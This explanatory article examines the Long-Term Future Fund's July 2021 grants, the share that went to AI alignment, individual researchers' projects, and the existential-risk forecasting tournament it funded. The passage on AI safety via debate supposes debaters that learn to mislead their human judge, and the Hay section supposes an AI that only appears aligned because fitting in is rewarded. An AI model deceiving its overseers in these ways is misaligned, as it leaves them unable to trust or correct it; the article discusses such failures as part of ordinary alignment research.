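# The Long-Term Future Fund's July 2021 Grant Recommendations

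## The fund, the 18 grants and the share that went to AI

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that operated from 2017 to 2026. It gave out donors' money, mostly in small grants, to reduce catastrophic risks and improve humanity's long-run future. The fund published payout reports, each listing a set of grants with their amounts and the reasoning behind them. One of these, *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), covers 18 grants totaling $982,469. More than half of the money went to AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and to training and supporting people who wanted to work on it.

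### The fund and its managers

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, built EA Funds in early 2017. Donors chose a fund, and its managers decided who received the money. Other funds on the platform covered animal welfare, global health and the movement's own infrastructure. The LTFF was the longtermist fund, meaning that its managers held that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, it focused on what *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues, 2023) called global catastrophic risks. The most serious of these are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

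EA Funds counts more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, over the LTFF's lifetime. The July 2021 grants make up a little under 3% of that money. The managers announced the fund's closure on 11 August 2026, the day EA Funds launched a successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*.

Fund managers investigated applications and voted on them in their spare time, usually for three to ten hours a week, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). This arrangement was partly deliberate. The outgoing leadership explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund had wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, such as safety research or running organisations, and only a minority of it on grants.

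Five managers wrote the July 2021 report. Asya Bergal had chaired the fund since February and also worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker. Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger were the other regular managers. Luisa Rodriguez was a guest manager in June and July. The fund had begun trying out guest managers that spring, appointing them temporarily and supervising them closely.

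The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described its method as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion, after which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran its own checks on each grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that managers scored each proposal. One researcher's grant received the top score from four of the six managers, a lower score from the fifth and none from the sixth. Hubinger stayed out of the vote and the final discussion on a grant to Adam Shimi, a researcher he was mentoring. The managers published no scores for the July grants. Each write-up has the name of the manager who argued for the grant, but it gives little information about how the others voted.

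### Money and new rules in 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and said it expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. To help cover the increase, its managers asked for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors. They received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

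The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains how such amounts were set. Six recommenders each estimated, for every applicant, how much value each additional dollar would add. The donors entered similar estimates for how far they wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of numbers, and the donors could then adjust the result. Habryka, one of the LTFF's own managers, was among the recommenders who advised Tallinn. Tallinn gave the $675,000 as general support, so nobody can trace it to particular grants. He gave the LTFF another $1,417,000 in the second half of the year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

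The July report also announced a change in how people applied. Until then, applicants had to meet one of three deadlines a year, which EA Funds had set for 2021 at 7 March, 13 June and 3 October. Decisions on the June applications were due by 9 July. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (Vollmer, 2021) abolished the rounds for the LTFF and its sister fund for movement infrastructure on 17 June, four days after the second deadline. Managers would now aim to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42, or faster if the applicant was in a hurry. The July 2021 grants therefore fall partly under the old system and partly under the new one.

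EA Funds also invited requests for $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases. The previous minimum was $10,000, and four of the July grants were smaller than that.

The other new rule let applicants take a grant without a public write-up. Bergal and Vollmer (2021) announced it on 13 November 2021 in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. They said that opting out would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly lower the chances of established organisations. Bergal explained that several people had held back from applying because they did not want a report about them online. The fund had already made some grants anonymously, two of them in the May 2021 list, but every recipient in the July list is named.

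### When the grants were made

The report covers most of April as well as May, June and July, though its label, "July 2021", marks only the end of that period. On the forum, a reader asked whether it covered just June and July, since the previous report was labelled May 2021. Bergal replied that the May report had covered grants up to March and early April, and that future reports would be labelled by the months they covered instead of the month of release.

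The fund's website gives the payout date as 2 October 2021 at the top of the page and as July 2021 in the introduction. EA Funds can't have paid all the grants on either date, because it paid grantees in monthly batches, typically about three and a half weeks after a decision. The October date looks like a bookkeeping entry for the whole set.

Bergal posted the report on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 18 January 2022, five and a half months after the period ended. The managers called it "substantially delayed". The delay had already confused at least one reader interested in donating, who saw no grants on the website after April and wondered whether the fund had made any. Vollmer answered that EA Funds had made dozens of grants since the last published reports.

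### The 18 grants

The table lists the grants from largest to smallest. Its last column shows how each grant counts in the AI shares calculated below.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Manager | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock | Forecasting tournament on existential risks | $200,000 (originally $572,000) | Bergal | Other |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Setting up the centre as an independent nonprofit | $177,000 | Bergal | AI governance |
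| Nick Hay | Simulations in which an AI must learn to fit in with a group, as a testbed for alignment | $150,000 | Hubinger | Alignment research |
| Aryeh Englander | Replacing income lost by going half-time for an AI safety PhD | $100,000 | Hubinger | Alignment training and support |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Extra money to raise research productivity during a PhD at Cambridge | $85,530 | Gleave | Alignment research |
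| Alex Flint | Independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency | $80,000 | Habryka | Alignment research |
| Joe Collman | Independent research on amplification, a family of methods for supervising AI with the help of AI | $35,000 | Gleave | Alignment research |
| James Bernardi | Eight months' salary for technical safety research with an Oxford doctoral student | $28,320 | Hubinger | Alignment research |
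| Thomas Moynihan | Six months' salary for a book on the history of longtermist thinking | $27,819 | Bergal | Other |
| Andrei Alexandru | Fees for a master's degree in machine learning | $27,645 | Hubinger | Alignment training and support |
| AI Safety Support | Six months' salary for JJ Hepburn to advise new safety researchers one-to-one | $25,000 | Hubinger | Alignment training and support |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | Research assistants to gather data on how long laws last | $11,440 | Bergal | Other |
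| Effective Altruism Switzerland | Four extra students in a summer research programme on existential risk | $11,094 | Bergal | Other |
| Dan Hendrycks | Competition for better measures of wellbeing (grant not taken up) | $10,000 | Hubinger | Other |
| Kai Sandbrink | Doctoral work on AI, with a view to relations between Chinese and Western researchers | $4,950 | Gleave | Alignment training and support |
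| ALLFED (Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters) | A student's research on feeding people after a nuclear war | $3,600 | Rodriguez | Other |
| Brad Saad | Philosophical work on whether we live in a simulation, and what risk follows | $3,500 | Gleave | Other |
| Fabio Haenel | Two-week summer school in science diplomacy | $1,571 | Bergal | Other |

These amounts add up to $982,469 only if the tournament is counted at $200,000. The report first listed it at $572,000, but another donor then covered $372,000 of the cost and the managers corrected the entry. They must have done so after the report appeared in January 2022, because the round's total was still about $1.4 million then, which matches the $1,354,469 total under the original figure.

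In September 2022 the managers made a second correction, adding a note that Hendrycks had not taken the $10,000. The total at the top of the page still includes that amount. Without it, the total would be $972,469.

Most of the grants are small. The median is about $27,700, roughly half the average of $54,600, and the three largest grants make up 54% of the money. Other funders helped pay for the two largest. They gave $372,000 for the tournament, and one of them gave $80,000 of the $257,000 that GovAI had asked for. Bergal and Hubinger wrote up six grants each, which together account for 78% of the money.

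### How much went to AI

The fund published no breakdown by cause. The shares here come from sorting the grants by their stated purposes, and someone else might sort a few of them differently.

Nine grants count as technical alignment: those to Hay, Englander, Krasheninnikov, Flint, Collman, Bernardi, Alexandru, AI Safety Support and Sandbrink. They come to $536,445, or 54.6% of the total. Of this, $378,850 paid for research by Hay, Krasheninnikov, Flint, Collman and Bernardi. The remaining $157,595 went to training, careers and support. Hubinger, Gleave and Habryka wrote up all nine.

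AI governance is research and practical work on the policies, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. Adding GovAI's $177,000 brings the AI total to $713,445, or 72.6%.

Some of the choices are debatable but make little difference. Sandbrink's doctorate was in experimental psychology, and Gleave found the case that it would directly improve AI safety "tenuous", but the grant was under $5,000. The AI share excludes Hendrycks's competition, although Hubinger thought that better measures of happiness might one day help with aligning AI systems. Krasheninnikov's grant matters more for the split within alignment. It counts as research because it supported a student who was already doing safety research. Counting it as training instead would give $293,320 for research and $243,125 for training and support.

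The size of the tournament grant matters far more than any of this. The tournament was about existential risk in general, so it isn't counted in the AI total. With the grant at its original $572,000, alignment's share of the round falls to 39.6% and AI's overall share to 52.7%, though the amount going to AI is unchanged. Alignment received more than half of what the LTFF eventually paid, but not of the round as the managers first reported it, in which the tournament grant was larger than all nine alignment grants combined.

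### The round beside its neighbours

The July report describes the smallest of the fund's three sets of grants labelled 2021. Figures for the last set come from *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022).

| Report | Period of the grants | Grants | Total | Average | Posted on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | November 2020 to early April 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | $61,100 | 27 May 2021 |
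| July 2021 | April to July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | $54,600 | 18 January 2022 |
| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,200 | 18 August 2022 |

Part of the dip is due to the July report covering a little under four months, while the others cover about five each. The monthly average was roughly $265,000, compared with $330,000 in the previous report and a little over $400,000 in the next. The rest of the dip is due to the tournament. If the LTFF had paid the full $572,000 for it, the monthly average would have been about $365,000, in line with steady growth. The May total also somewhat overstates the fund's spending, because the managers expected to get up to $220,000 of it back. The three reports total about $4.7 million, within the range the managers had forecast for the year, though the first covers part of 2020.

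The fund's write-ups got shorter as it made more grants. Bergal published the May report within two months of the last decisions. The July report still has at least a paragraph of reasoning on every grant. Its managers showed each entry to the grantee before publication, which may have softened some of the criticism. The December report has shorter entries, many of them a single line, which Bergal and colleagues attributed to the larger number of grants and limited time.

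Bergal and colleagues did not say how many applications they received for the July period or what share they accepted, and they did not describe the proposals they turned down. They also did not say whether any recipient had opted out of the public list, an option that EA Funds had made explicit two months before the report appeared. For December, they reported that they had accepted 54% of applications, excluding those they rejected at first glance, and had left out two grants at the recipients' request. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported a 71% acceptance rate at the sister fund for movement infrastructure for May to August 2021, almost the same months as the July report, and conceded that it seemed high at first glance.

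The LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, or about one in six, according to fund figures that Bergal published later. That count probably includes applications rejected at first glance, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 54%. It is unknown where the July round fell between the two rates.

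## Grants to AI alignment researchers

The nine alignment grants went to people at very different career stages. Nick Hay already had a doctorate in machine learning and a place at a leading research centre, while Andrei Alexandru was a software engineer hoping to enter the field. The managers' reasons varied as much, and Hubinger and Gleave each referred readers to the fund's previous report for some of theirs. Bergal and colleagues later corrected two other entries on the July page but added nothing about how any of the alignment grants had turned out.

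### Nick Hay and learning to fit in

Hay's $150,000 grant was the largest of the nine, and Hubinger was probably more excited about it than about any other in the report. It paid for research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Hay was a visiting scholar. He planned to build simulated environments that already contained a group of agents, each with a role. The AI being tested would join the group and have to work out what roles the others played, then fill one of them, much as people learn the customs of a place they move to.

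Hubinger judged the project as a benchmark, a standard task on which researchers compare AI systems. He looked for benchmarks that were "hard for an interesting reason", not just because they needed more computing power, so that researchers would learn something about alignment by solving them. He thought fitting in met this standard because nobody can define the task exactly. The AI would probably have to learn it from feedback in complicated ways, and he expected this to expose real problems in alignment.

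Hubinger listed no doubts about the grant, but an argument he made about a different project in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report suggests one. He said that developers can't really control what kind of agent deep learning produces just by changing the training setup, the data or environment, and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). An AI trained in Hay's environments might fit in because it had adopted the group's aims, or only because fitting in was rewarded, and its behaviour in the simulation could look the same either way. This matters less for a benchmark than for a training method, since researchers can learn from a test without trusting every system that passes it. Still, a pass would be weak evidence that a system was aligned. Its value as evidence would also depend on the group, since fitting in with badly behaved agents doesn't make an AI safer.

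Part of Hubinger's confidence came from Hay's advisers, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Russell had also supervised Hay's doctorate. Critch and Hay soon founded a company, Encultured AI, whose plans closely resembled the project that the LTFF had funded. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* (Critch and Hay, 2022) proposed testing AI in simulations of simplified human-like cultures. It argued that people come to share values largely by acquiring a culture, especially in childhood, and that developers could design AI to acquire human culture in a similar way. Critch and Hay began with a physics engine for a virtual world in which people and artificial agents could interact.

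The company didn't stay with that plan. *Encultured AI, Part 2* explains that healthcare was nearly the founders' first choice of business, but they chose a video game platform because privacy rules made healthcare a difficult source of data. By 2024 Critch had moved to healthcare. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he described a service that collects patients' medical records, researches their health questions and helps them prepare for appointments. His new aim, which has little to do with whether an AI can learn a role in a group, was to strengthen industries that serve people so that AI doesn't gradually push humans out of the economy.

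The grant may have helped Hay and Critch develop the idea for the company, but Hay was already interested in the subject. *Mammalian Value Systems*, which he wrote with Gopal Sarma in 2016, argued that research on the emotions mammals share should inform AI alignment. Hubinger's trust in the advisers was well placed in the sense that one of them cared enough about the subject to build a company around it. The company's history doesn't show whether the simulations produced the alignment insights Hubinger hoped for.

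### Alex Flint and the assumptions behind the problems

Flint received $80,000 for conceptual work. He had been doing independent alignment research for about a year, and Habryka considered his work among the best by independent researchers. Flint wanted to identify the "frames" of AI research, the assumptions researchers rely on without noticing, so that they could decide whether to keep them.

For example, Flint defined an optimising system by how it changes over time, which avoids having to explain what it means for a system to want a result. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, which he called the basin of attraction. In a forum comment collected in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, he explained that a bomb doesn't qualify because its target states aren't few compared with the states it could start from. An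 AI that systematically dismantled things would qualify, even though the damage might look similar.

Flint applied similar scrutiny to how concepts refer to things. One proposal is that a concept refers to whatever someone optimised it to refer to. Finding out what "thermodynamics" refers to would then require examining the goals and concepts of the people who shaped the word. Those concepts would need explaining too, by examining the people who shaped them, and so on. Flint's objection shows that the proposal assumes part of what it was meant to explain, though it doesn't solve the problem of reference.

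Habryka gave two reasons for funding work like Flint's. The first was that alignment was a very young field in which many problems had no clear formulation, and more researchers could make progress once someone had stated the problems properly. The second was that researchers are tempted to replace the hard problems of alignment with easier ones, which bring faster progress and prestige, even when the results are less useful. Habryka thought such work would help the field stay focused on its core problems.

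The second argument is a good reason to fund somebody like Flint, but conceptual research can make the same substitution, because a neat definition of agency is easier to produce than a solution to the problem that made agency interesting. Habryka was aware of something like this. He wrote that Flint's simplifications sometimes lost something important, but he thought the loss could be useful because it helped show where the important parts were. That may be true, but it makes the research hard to evaluate, since even a failed simplification counts as informative.

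Flint ran into this difficulty when he reviewed a post on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that treating something as an agent is a way of predicting what it will do. In a comment shown on his Alignment Forum profile, Flint agreed that there is no objective answer to whether a system is truly an agent. He then asked what people who accept this should do about AI risk, and found no answer in Dennett's idea.

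Flint continued to write about the subjects in his application. His profile, which still described him as an independent alignment researcher in April 2025, includes a series of posts called *The accumulation of knowledge*. On 3 December 2022 he also published *Logical induction for software engineers*, which explains other people's theory of how to hold sensible beliefs about logical claims before having time to work them out. The theory treats beliefs as prices in a betting market and requires that no efficient strategy can make unlimited money from them. The post came out at least sixteen months after the grant, and Habryka didn't say how long the $80,000 was meant to last, so the post may be unrelated to the grant.

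### Joe Collman and AI safety via debate

Collman's $35,000 grant was his third from the fund, after grants in November 2019 and September 2020. He worked on amplification, which tries to address the problem that people can't reliably correct an AI whose work is too difficult for them to check. In a simple version, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly. The new AI becomes the assistant for harder questions, and the process repeats.

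AI safety via debate is a related method in which two AIs argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the AI that won. The hope is that it's easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. If so, a judge who couldn't have answered the question alone could still recognise the better answer, and training would reward honesty.

This depends on the debate's equilibrium, a situation in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. If both debaters mislead the judge in equilibrium, more training may only make them better at misleading. Collman proposed splitting a debater into separate agents, one of them behind a "veil of ignorance", and argued that this would lead to better equilibria. In political philosophy, the phrase describes people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in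 it. The general idea is that someone who doesn't know which choice will benefit them has less reason to be partial.

Gleave found the design promising but couldn't assess it fully, because Collman hadn't yet written it up in detail. He also credited Collman with finding a new problem in debate, which he considered less pressing than some others but didn't describe in his explanation of the grant.

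Gleave hesitated mainly because Collman had produced little that others could examine. He would normally expect someone who had been funded for several years to have a clear record of successful projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk and might not produce results quickly, but warned that he would give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

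The decision looks generous by the standard Gleave had set in the spring. He argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's May report that long-term independent research should meet "a fairly high bar", since it's hard to be productive in isolation. He accepted Adam Shimi's application partly because Shimi had research experience from a doctorate, talked to Hubinger for about an hour a week and wanted to join an organisation. Gleave mentioned nothing comparable for Collman. Daniel Eth, a guest manager that spring, had also discussed the risks of repeatedly funding an independent researcher, Tegan McCaslin. He worried about a lack of feedback and advised sharing unfinished work more widely. McCaslin, who was also receiving a third grant, had at least a report and a draft of another.

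The high risk of the research can explain a lack of results, but not why a promising idea had no detailed write-up. A short account of the veil-of-ignorance design would have let Gleave and others look for mistakes in it. Gleave's warning addressed the right problem, though he could have made a write-up a condition of this grant instead of a consideration for the next one.

### Two ways of supporting a doctorate

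Aryeh Englander worked on AI at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the largest research laboratories affiliated with the US government. The fund gave him $100,000 to replace the income he lost by working half-time while he studied for a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal", although it was the second largest of the nine.

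He worried that Englander would do less work at APL, some of which might have been directly useful for safety, and would spend years on a degree from a university with little name recognition elsewhere. The case for the grant was that APL might become an important developer of AI, in which case it would be good to have people there who understood AI safety. Englander needed a doctorate to lead a safety project there.

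Much of this rested on Englander's assurances to the managers that a doctorate was required, that APL thought well of the university and that he planned to stay at APL. Hubinger made clear that these claims came from Englander but didn't mention checking them with anyone at the laboratory. The first two would have been easy to check. The plan to stay was the riskiest part, because most of the degree's value would disappear if Englander left, and no reference could have guaranteed that he wouldn't.

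The grant had an advantage over much of the fund's support for students. In May, Gleave had argued that paying for someone's doctorate rarely changes their career, because most talented applicants find the money elsewhere. But if Englander was right about APL's rules, the doctorate would make him eligible for a position he couldn't otherwise hold.

The $85,530 grant to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, already a doctoral student, was meant to make him more productive at Cambridge. Gleave relied on a calculation from the fund's May report, where he had estimated that an extra $20,000 a year could buy two to eight more hours of productive work a week by paying for things such as cleaning or home office equipment. That comes to between $50 and $200 an hour. Gleave would be very excited to pay $50 an hour for a median junior safety researcher, slightly favour paying $100 and lean against paying $200. He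 added that these limits could be four times higher or lower depending on the person.

At $100 an hour, Krasheninnikov's grant would need to buy about 855 hours of work. Gleave didn't say what period the grant covered, but over three years of fifty weeks this would be a little under six hours a week, within Gleave's range. The hours are a guess, however, and Gleave cited no record of how earlier recipients had used such money.

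Another of Gleave's reasons for supporting existing researchers was that a larger field has to spend more effort on communication. He would rather have ten people who each produced 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produced one. But students who already have a place are likely to stay in research without a grant, so the money probably does less to change their careers.

Krasheninnikov was a safer choice than an anonymous Oxford student whom Gleave had supported in May. Gleave thought there was about a 25% chance that the student wouldn't switch to work relevant to the long-term future within three years. Krasheninnikov had already done AI safety research, and his adviser, David Krueger, shared his interests. The fund had also promised up to $200,000 for Krueger's new group.

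### Backing people when the project was in doubt

James Bernardi received $28,320 for eight months of work with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. They planned to build a working demonstration of a pessimistic agent that Cohen and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described in theory. The agent gives weight to the worse possibilities that it can't yet rule out, so it avoids risky actions with unfamiliar consequences.

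Hubinger had never been convinced by the demonstration. He suspected that the theory's guarantees would fail in deep learning, for the same reason that raises a doubt about Hay's environments. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May report, he defended its $3,273 grant to David Reber for the same project. He argued that researchers with a strong record should have "a sort of tenure", so that the fund supports their ideas even when its managers don't find them compelling. Cohen had such a record and was enthusiastic about working with Reber, so Hubinger extended the argument to Reber.

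Reber then stopped working with Cohen, and Bernardi took over. Hubinger wrote that his thoughts were mostly the same as before, but two of his earlier reasons had become weaker. He had expected the project to teach Reber skills for later theoretical work, which he found more exciting, and he said nothing similar about Bernardi. He had also applied a lower bar because Reber's request was so small, but Bernardi's grant was almost nine times as large. Hubinger had said size was only a minor factor, so the grant rested mainly on Cohen's record and Hubinger's reluctance to second-guess Cohen's choice of collaborators.

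This has some merit, because funders who support only the ideas they already like will miss some good ones, and Cohen knew the project better than Hubinger did. But Cohen's record was in research, which gave less evidence about who would work well with him. Reber's departure was a reason to examine the second choice more closely. Hubinger did note that Bernardi was a solid machine learning engineer, which mattered because the project's main task was to build something.

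JJ Hepburn's grant was even less tied to a project. Hepburn worked through AI Safety Support, an organisation with an uncertain future, giving one-to-one advice to people trying to enter AI safety. The fund paid him $25,000 for six months so that he could keep advising people and decide what to do next, even if the organisation closed. Hubinger thought that Hepburn would otherwise have to take an ordinary job. Hubinger had no firm view of what Hepburn should do and suggested that operations work might also suit him.

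This is a reasonable use of a small grant, since a capable person who leaves the field may not come back. It also left the fund with little evidence for judging the result. Hubinger said that Hepburn was doing good work, but he didn't say how many people Hepburn had advised or what those people went on to do. In an earlier round, Habryka had asked for more evidence when he reviewed the AI Safety Camp, a programme for aspiring researchers. He looked at what participants had produced and noted that no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on it.

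The managers cited no references in any of the nine alignment write-ups, although Bergal and Rodriguez cited them for other grants in the report. The managers may have asked for references without mentioning them. They mostly mentioned advisers, interviews and their own opinion of an applicant's work.

### Newcomers and possible harm

Alexandru's grant shows how much the managers favoured training. The fund paid $27,645 for his master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger said that he was generally in favour of funding committed people who wanted to learn machine learning or gain a qualification in it, and that Alexandru's application hadn't much changed that view. Alexandru was clearly interested in safety but not yet very knowledgeable or experienced. Open Philanthropy had already paid for him to study the subject on his own.

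Gleave had been more suspicious of such applications. He pointed out in May that good students can often get money from universities, governments or their advisers, so a fund like the LTFF will see disproportionately many applicants whom other funders have rejected. He set this worry aside for Amon Elders, who had five doctoral offers but was ineligible for most other funding. Hubinger didn't say whether Alexandru had other funding options. That would have been useful to know, though Gleave's worry is weaker in this case because a master's degree is often harder to get funded than a doctorate.

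Hubinger also looked for signs that Alexandru might harm the field and found no strongly negative ones. He didn't believe that AI safety was very short of funding, so he had little reason to fear that a failed master's degree would take money from something better. The check makes sense because a person who damaged the field's reputation or misled other researchers could do much more harm than wasted tuition fees.

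The managers applied the check less thoroughly to research itself. Kai Sandbrink received $4,950 towards a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford. He planned to use ideas from cognitive science to improve reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. Gleave expected most of the benefit to come from Sandbrink's later career. Sandbrink had a master's degree in China studies from Peking University and hoped to spend part of the doctorate there. Gleave argued that closer contact between Chinese and Western researchers would help them share safety techniques and develop common standards, which matters because a single misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe.

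Better reinforcement learning can also make AI systems more capable without making them safer, and researchers who share safety techniques may share other advances too. Gleave discussed neither possibility. One student with less than $5,000 was unlikely to make much difference to either, so the omission hardly counts against this grant. But the fund supported many people at the start of their careers, and when its managers looked for potential harm from those grants, they focused on character and commitment, and much less on what the research might make possible.

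## Grants for forecasting, AI governance and other work

The nine grants outside technical alignment totaled $446,024. Most of that went to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a forecasting tournament proposed by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock. The tournament has since produced hundreds of pages of forecasts, and the outcomes of some of its questions are already known.

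### The plan for the tournament

The three organisers wanted to ask subject experts and superforecasters the same questions about existential risk. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had made them famous through his research and a popular book. Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, was a superforecaster himself. Atanasov, a decision psychologist, had worked with Tetlock before.

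In Bergal and colleagues' summary of the proposal, experts would choose 10 long-run questions about existential risks and 20 short-run questions about early warning signs, then give their own forecasts and reasons. Two groups of superforecasters would answer the same 30 questions.

For the short-run questions, the organisers planned to use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasting 90% instead would worsen it to 0.25.

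This rule can't be used to pay people for forecasts of extinction by 2100, so the organisers chose reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. It rewards forecasters for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

Each group of superforecasters would then join half of the experts. The combined team would write the most persuasive case it could for the superforecasters' median forecasts, and would be paid more the further the other team's experts moved towards those forecasts. This assumed that the superforecasters were closer to the truth than the experts. If they weren't, teams would be paid more for misleading the experts further.

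The last stage involved a representative national sample of the public. Half would see only the superforecasters' numbers, and the other half would also see the explanations. The organisers could then compare the two groups to measure how much good explanations improved accuracy. They expected to settle the short-run questions after one to three years.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Suppose five forecasters on one team put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, so their median is 2%. Two people on the other team answer 3% and 6%, which are 1 and 4 percentage points from that median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a version in which the prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance, so the person who answered 3% earns sixteen times as much as the person who answered 6%. If the forecaster at 10% had said 50%, neither prize would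 change, because the median would still be 2%.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other might settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagined three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none could then gain by changing their answer alone. The same would be true if they all said 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assumed that one forecaster always does the work and that the others know this, which makes doing the work the best strategy for the others too.

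This only holds if everyone who works hard on the question expects the others to reach the same answer, which is very doubtful for existential risk. Someone who studies AI and concludes that the risk is 10%, but expects the other team to say 1%, earns more by saying 1%. The paper argues that forecasters with strong records have little reason to suspect one another of bias, but they earned those records on questions whose answers were known much sooner.

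Some experimental evidence supported reciprocal scoring. In a randomised study, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no such incentive. The researchers could only compare the groups on questions whose answers they could check, so the study provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for forecasts about 2100.

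The organisers' own paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), called reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and advised treating it warily until it had helped to predict real outcomes. It also proposed asking forecasters for two numbers, their own estimate and a prediction of what others would say. The tournament did this, so the person who believed in a 10% risk could say so. But the reciprocal score depended only on the prediction about other people, so it didn't directly reward an honest estimate of the risk.

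### What Bergal wanted and what the organisers ran

Bergal hoped for estimates that outsiders would find more credible than the best existing ones, which she guessed were those of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger similarly pointed out that many people cited Ord's figures although they were one person's forecasts across several specialised fields. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer and the LTFF's former guest manager, remembered having to piece together estimates of nuclear risk from a few scattered sources.

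Bergal expected the credibility to come mainly from Tetlock's reputation. Because the organisers knew more about forecasting than about existential risk, she asked Max Daniel, a manager at the LTFF's sister fund for movement infrastructure, to check in with them and introduce them to people in the field.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, organised it and recruited 169 participants. Rose Hadshar and the institute later reported that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, but their table has AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so they almost certainly swapped the two figures.

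The tournament was much larger than proposed. The institute counts 172 questions, while Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59, probably because many questions covered several dates. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of debate. The main tournament excluded engineered pathogens because some funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. Most participants answered a question about them in a separate survey afterwards.

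### The risk estimates

The institute released the results in July 2023 with a post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert gave a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups disagreed more about extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000.

| Cause | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120: Ord |
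|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

Ord's numbers should be somewhat higher than the tournament's, because an existential catastrophe can also leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, and because his numbers cover twenty more years. But on nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' estimate was close to Ord's and the experts' was well above it. On AI, both groups' estimates were far below Ord's. He thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while they thought it was only about five times as dangerous.

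When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the lower estimates. For a fund deciding how to allocate additional money, this preference may matter more than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

It is less clear how credible outsiders should find the forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published a version of the work in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, and Clancy used the forecasts to study whether the dangers of new technology could outweigh the benefits of faster science. Neither would have been likely with the philosopher Ord's personal estimates alone. But about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so a sceptic could say that the expert forecasts came partly from the same circle as Ord's estimates.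 Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%).

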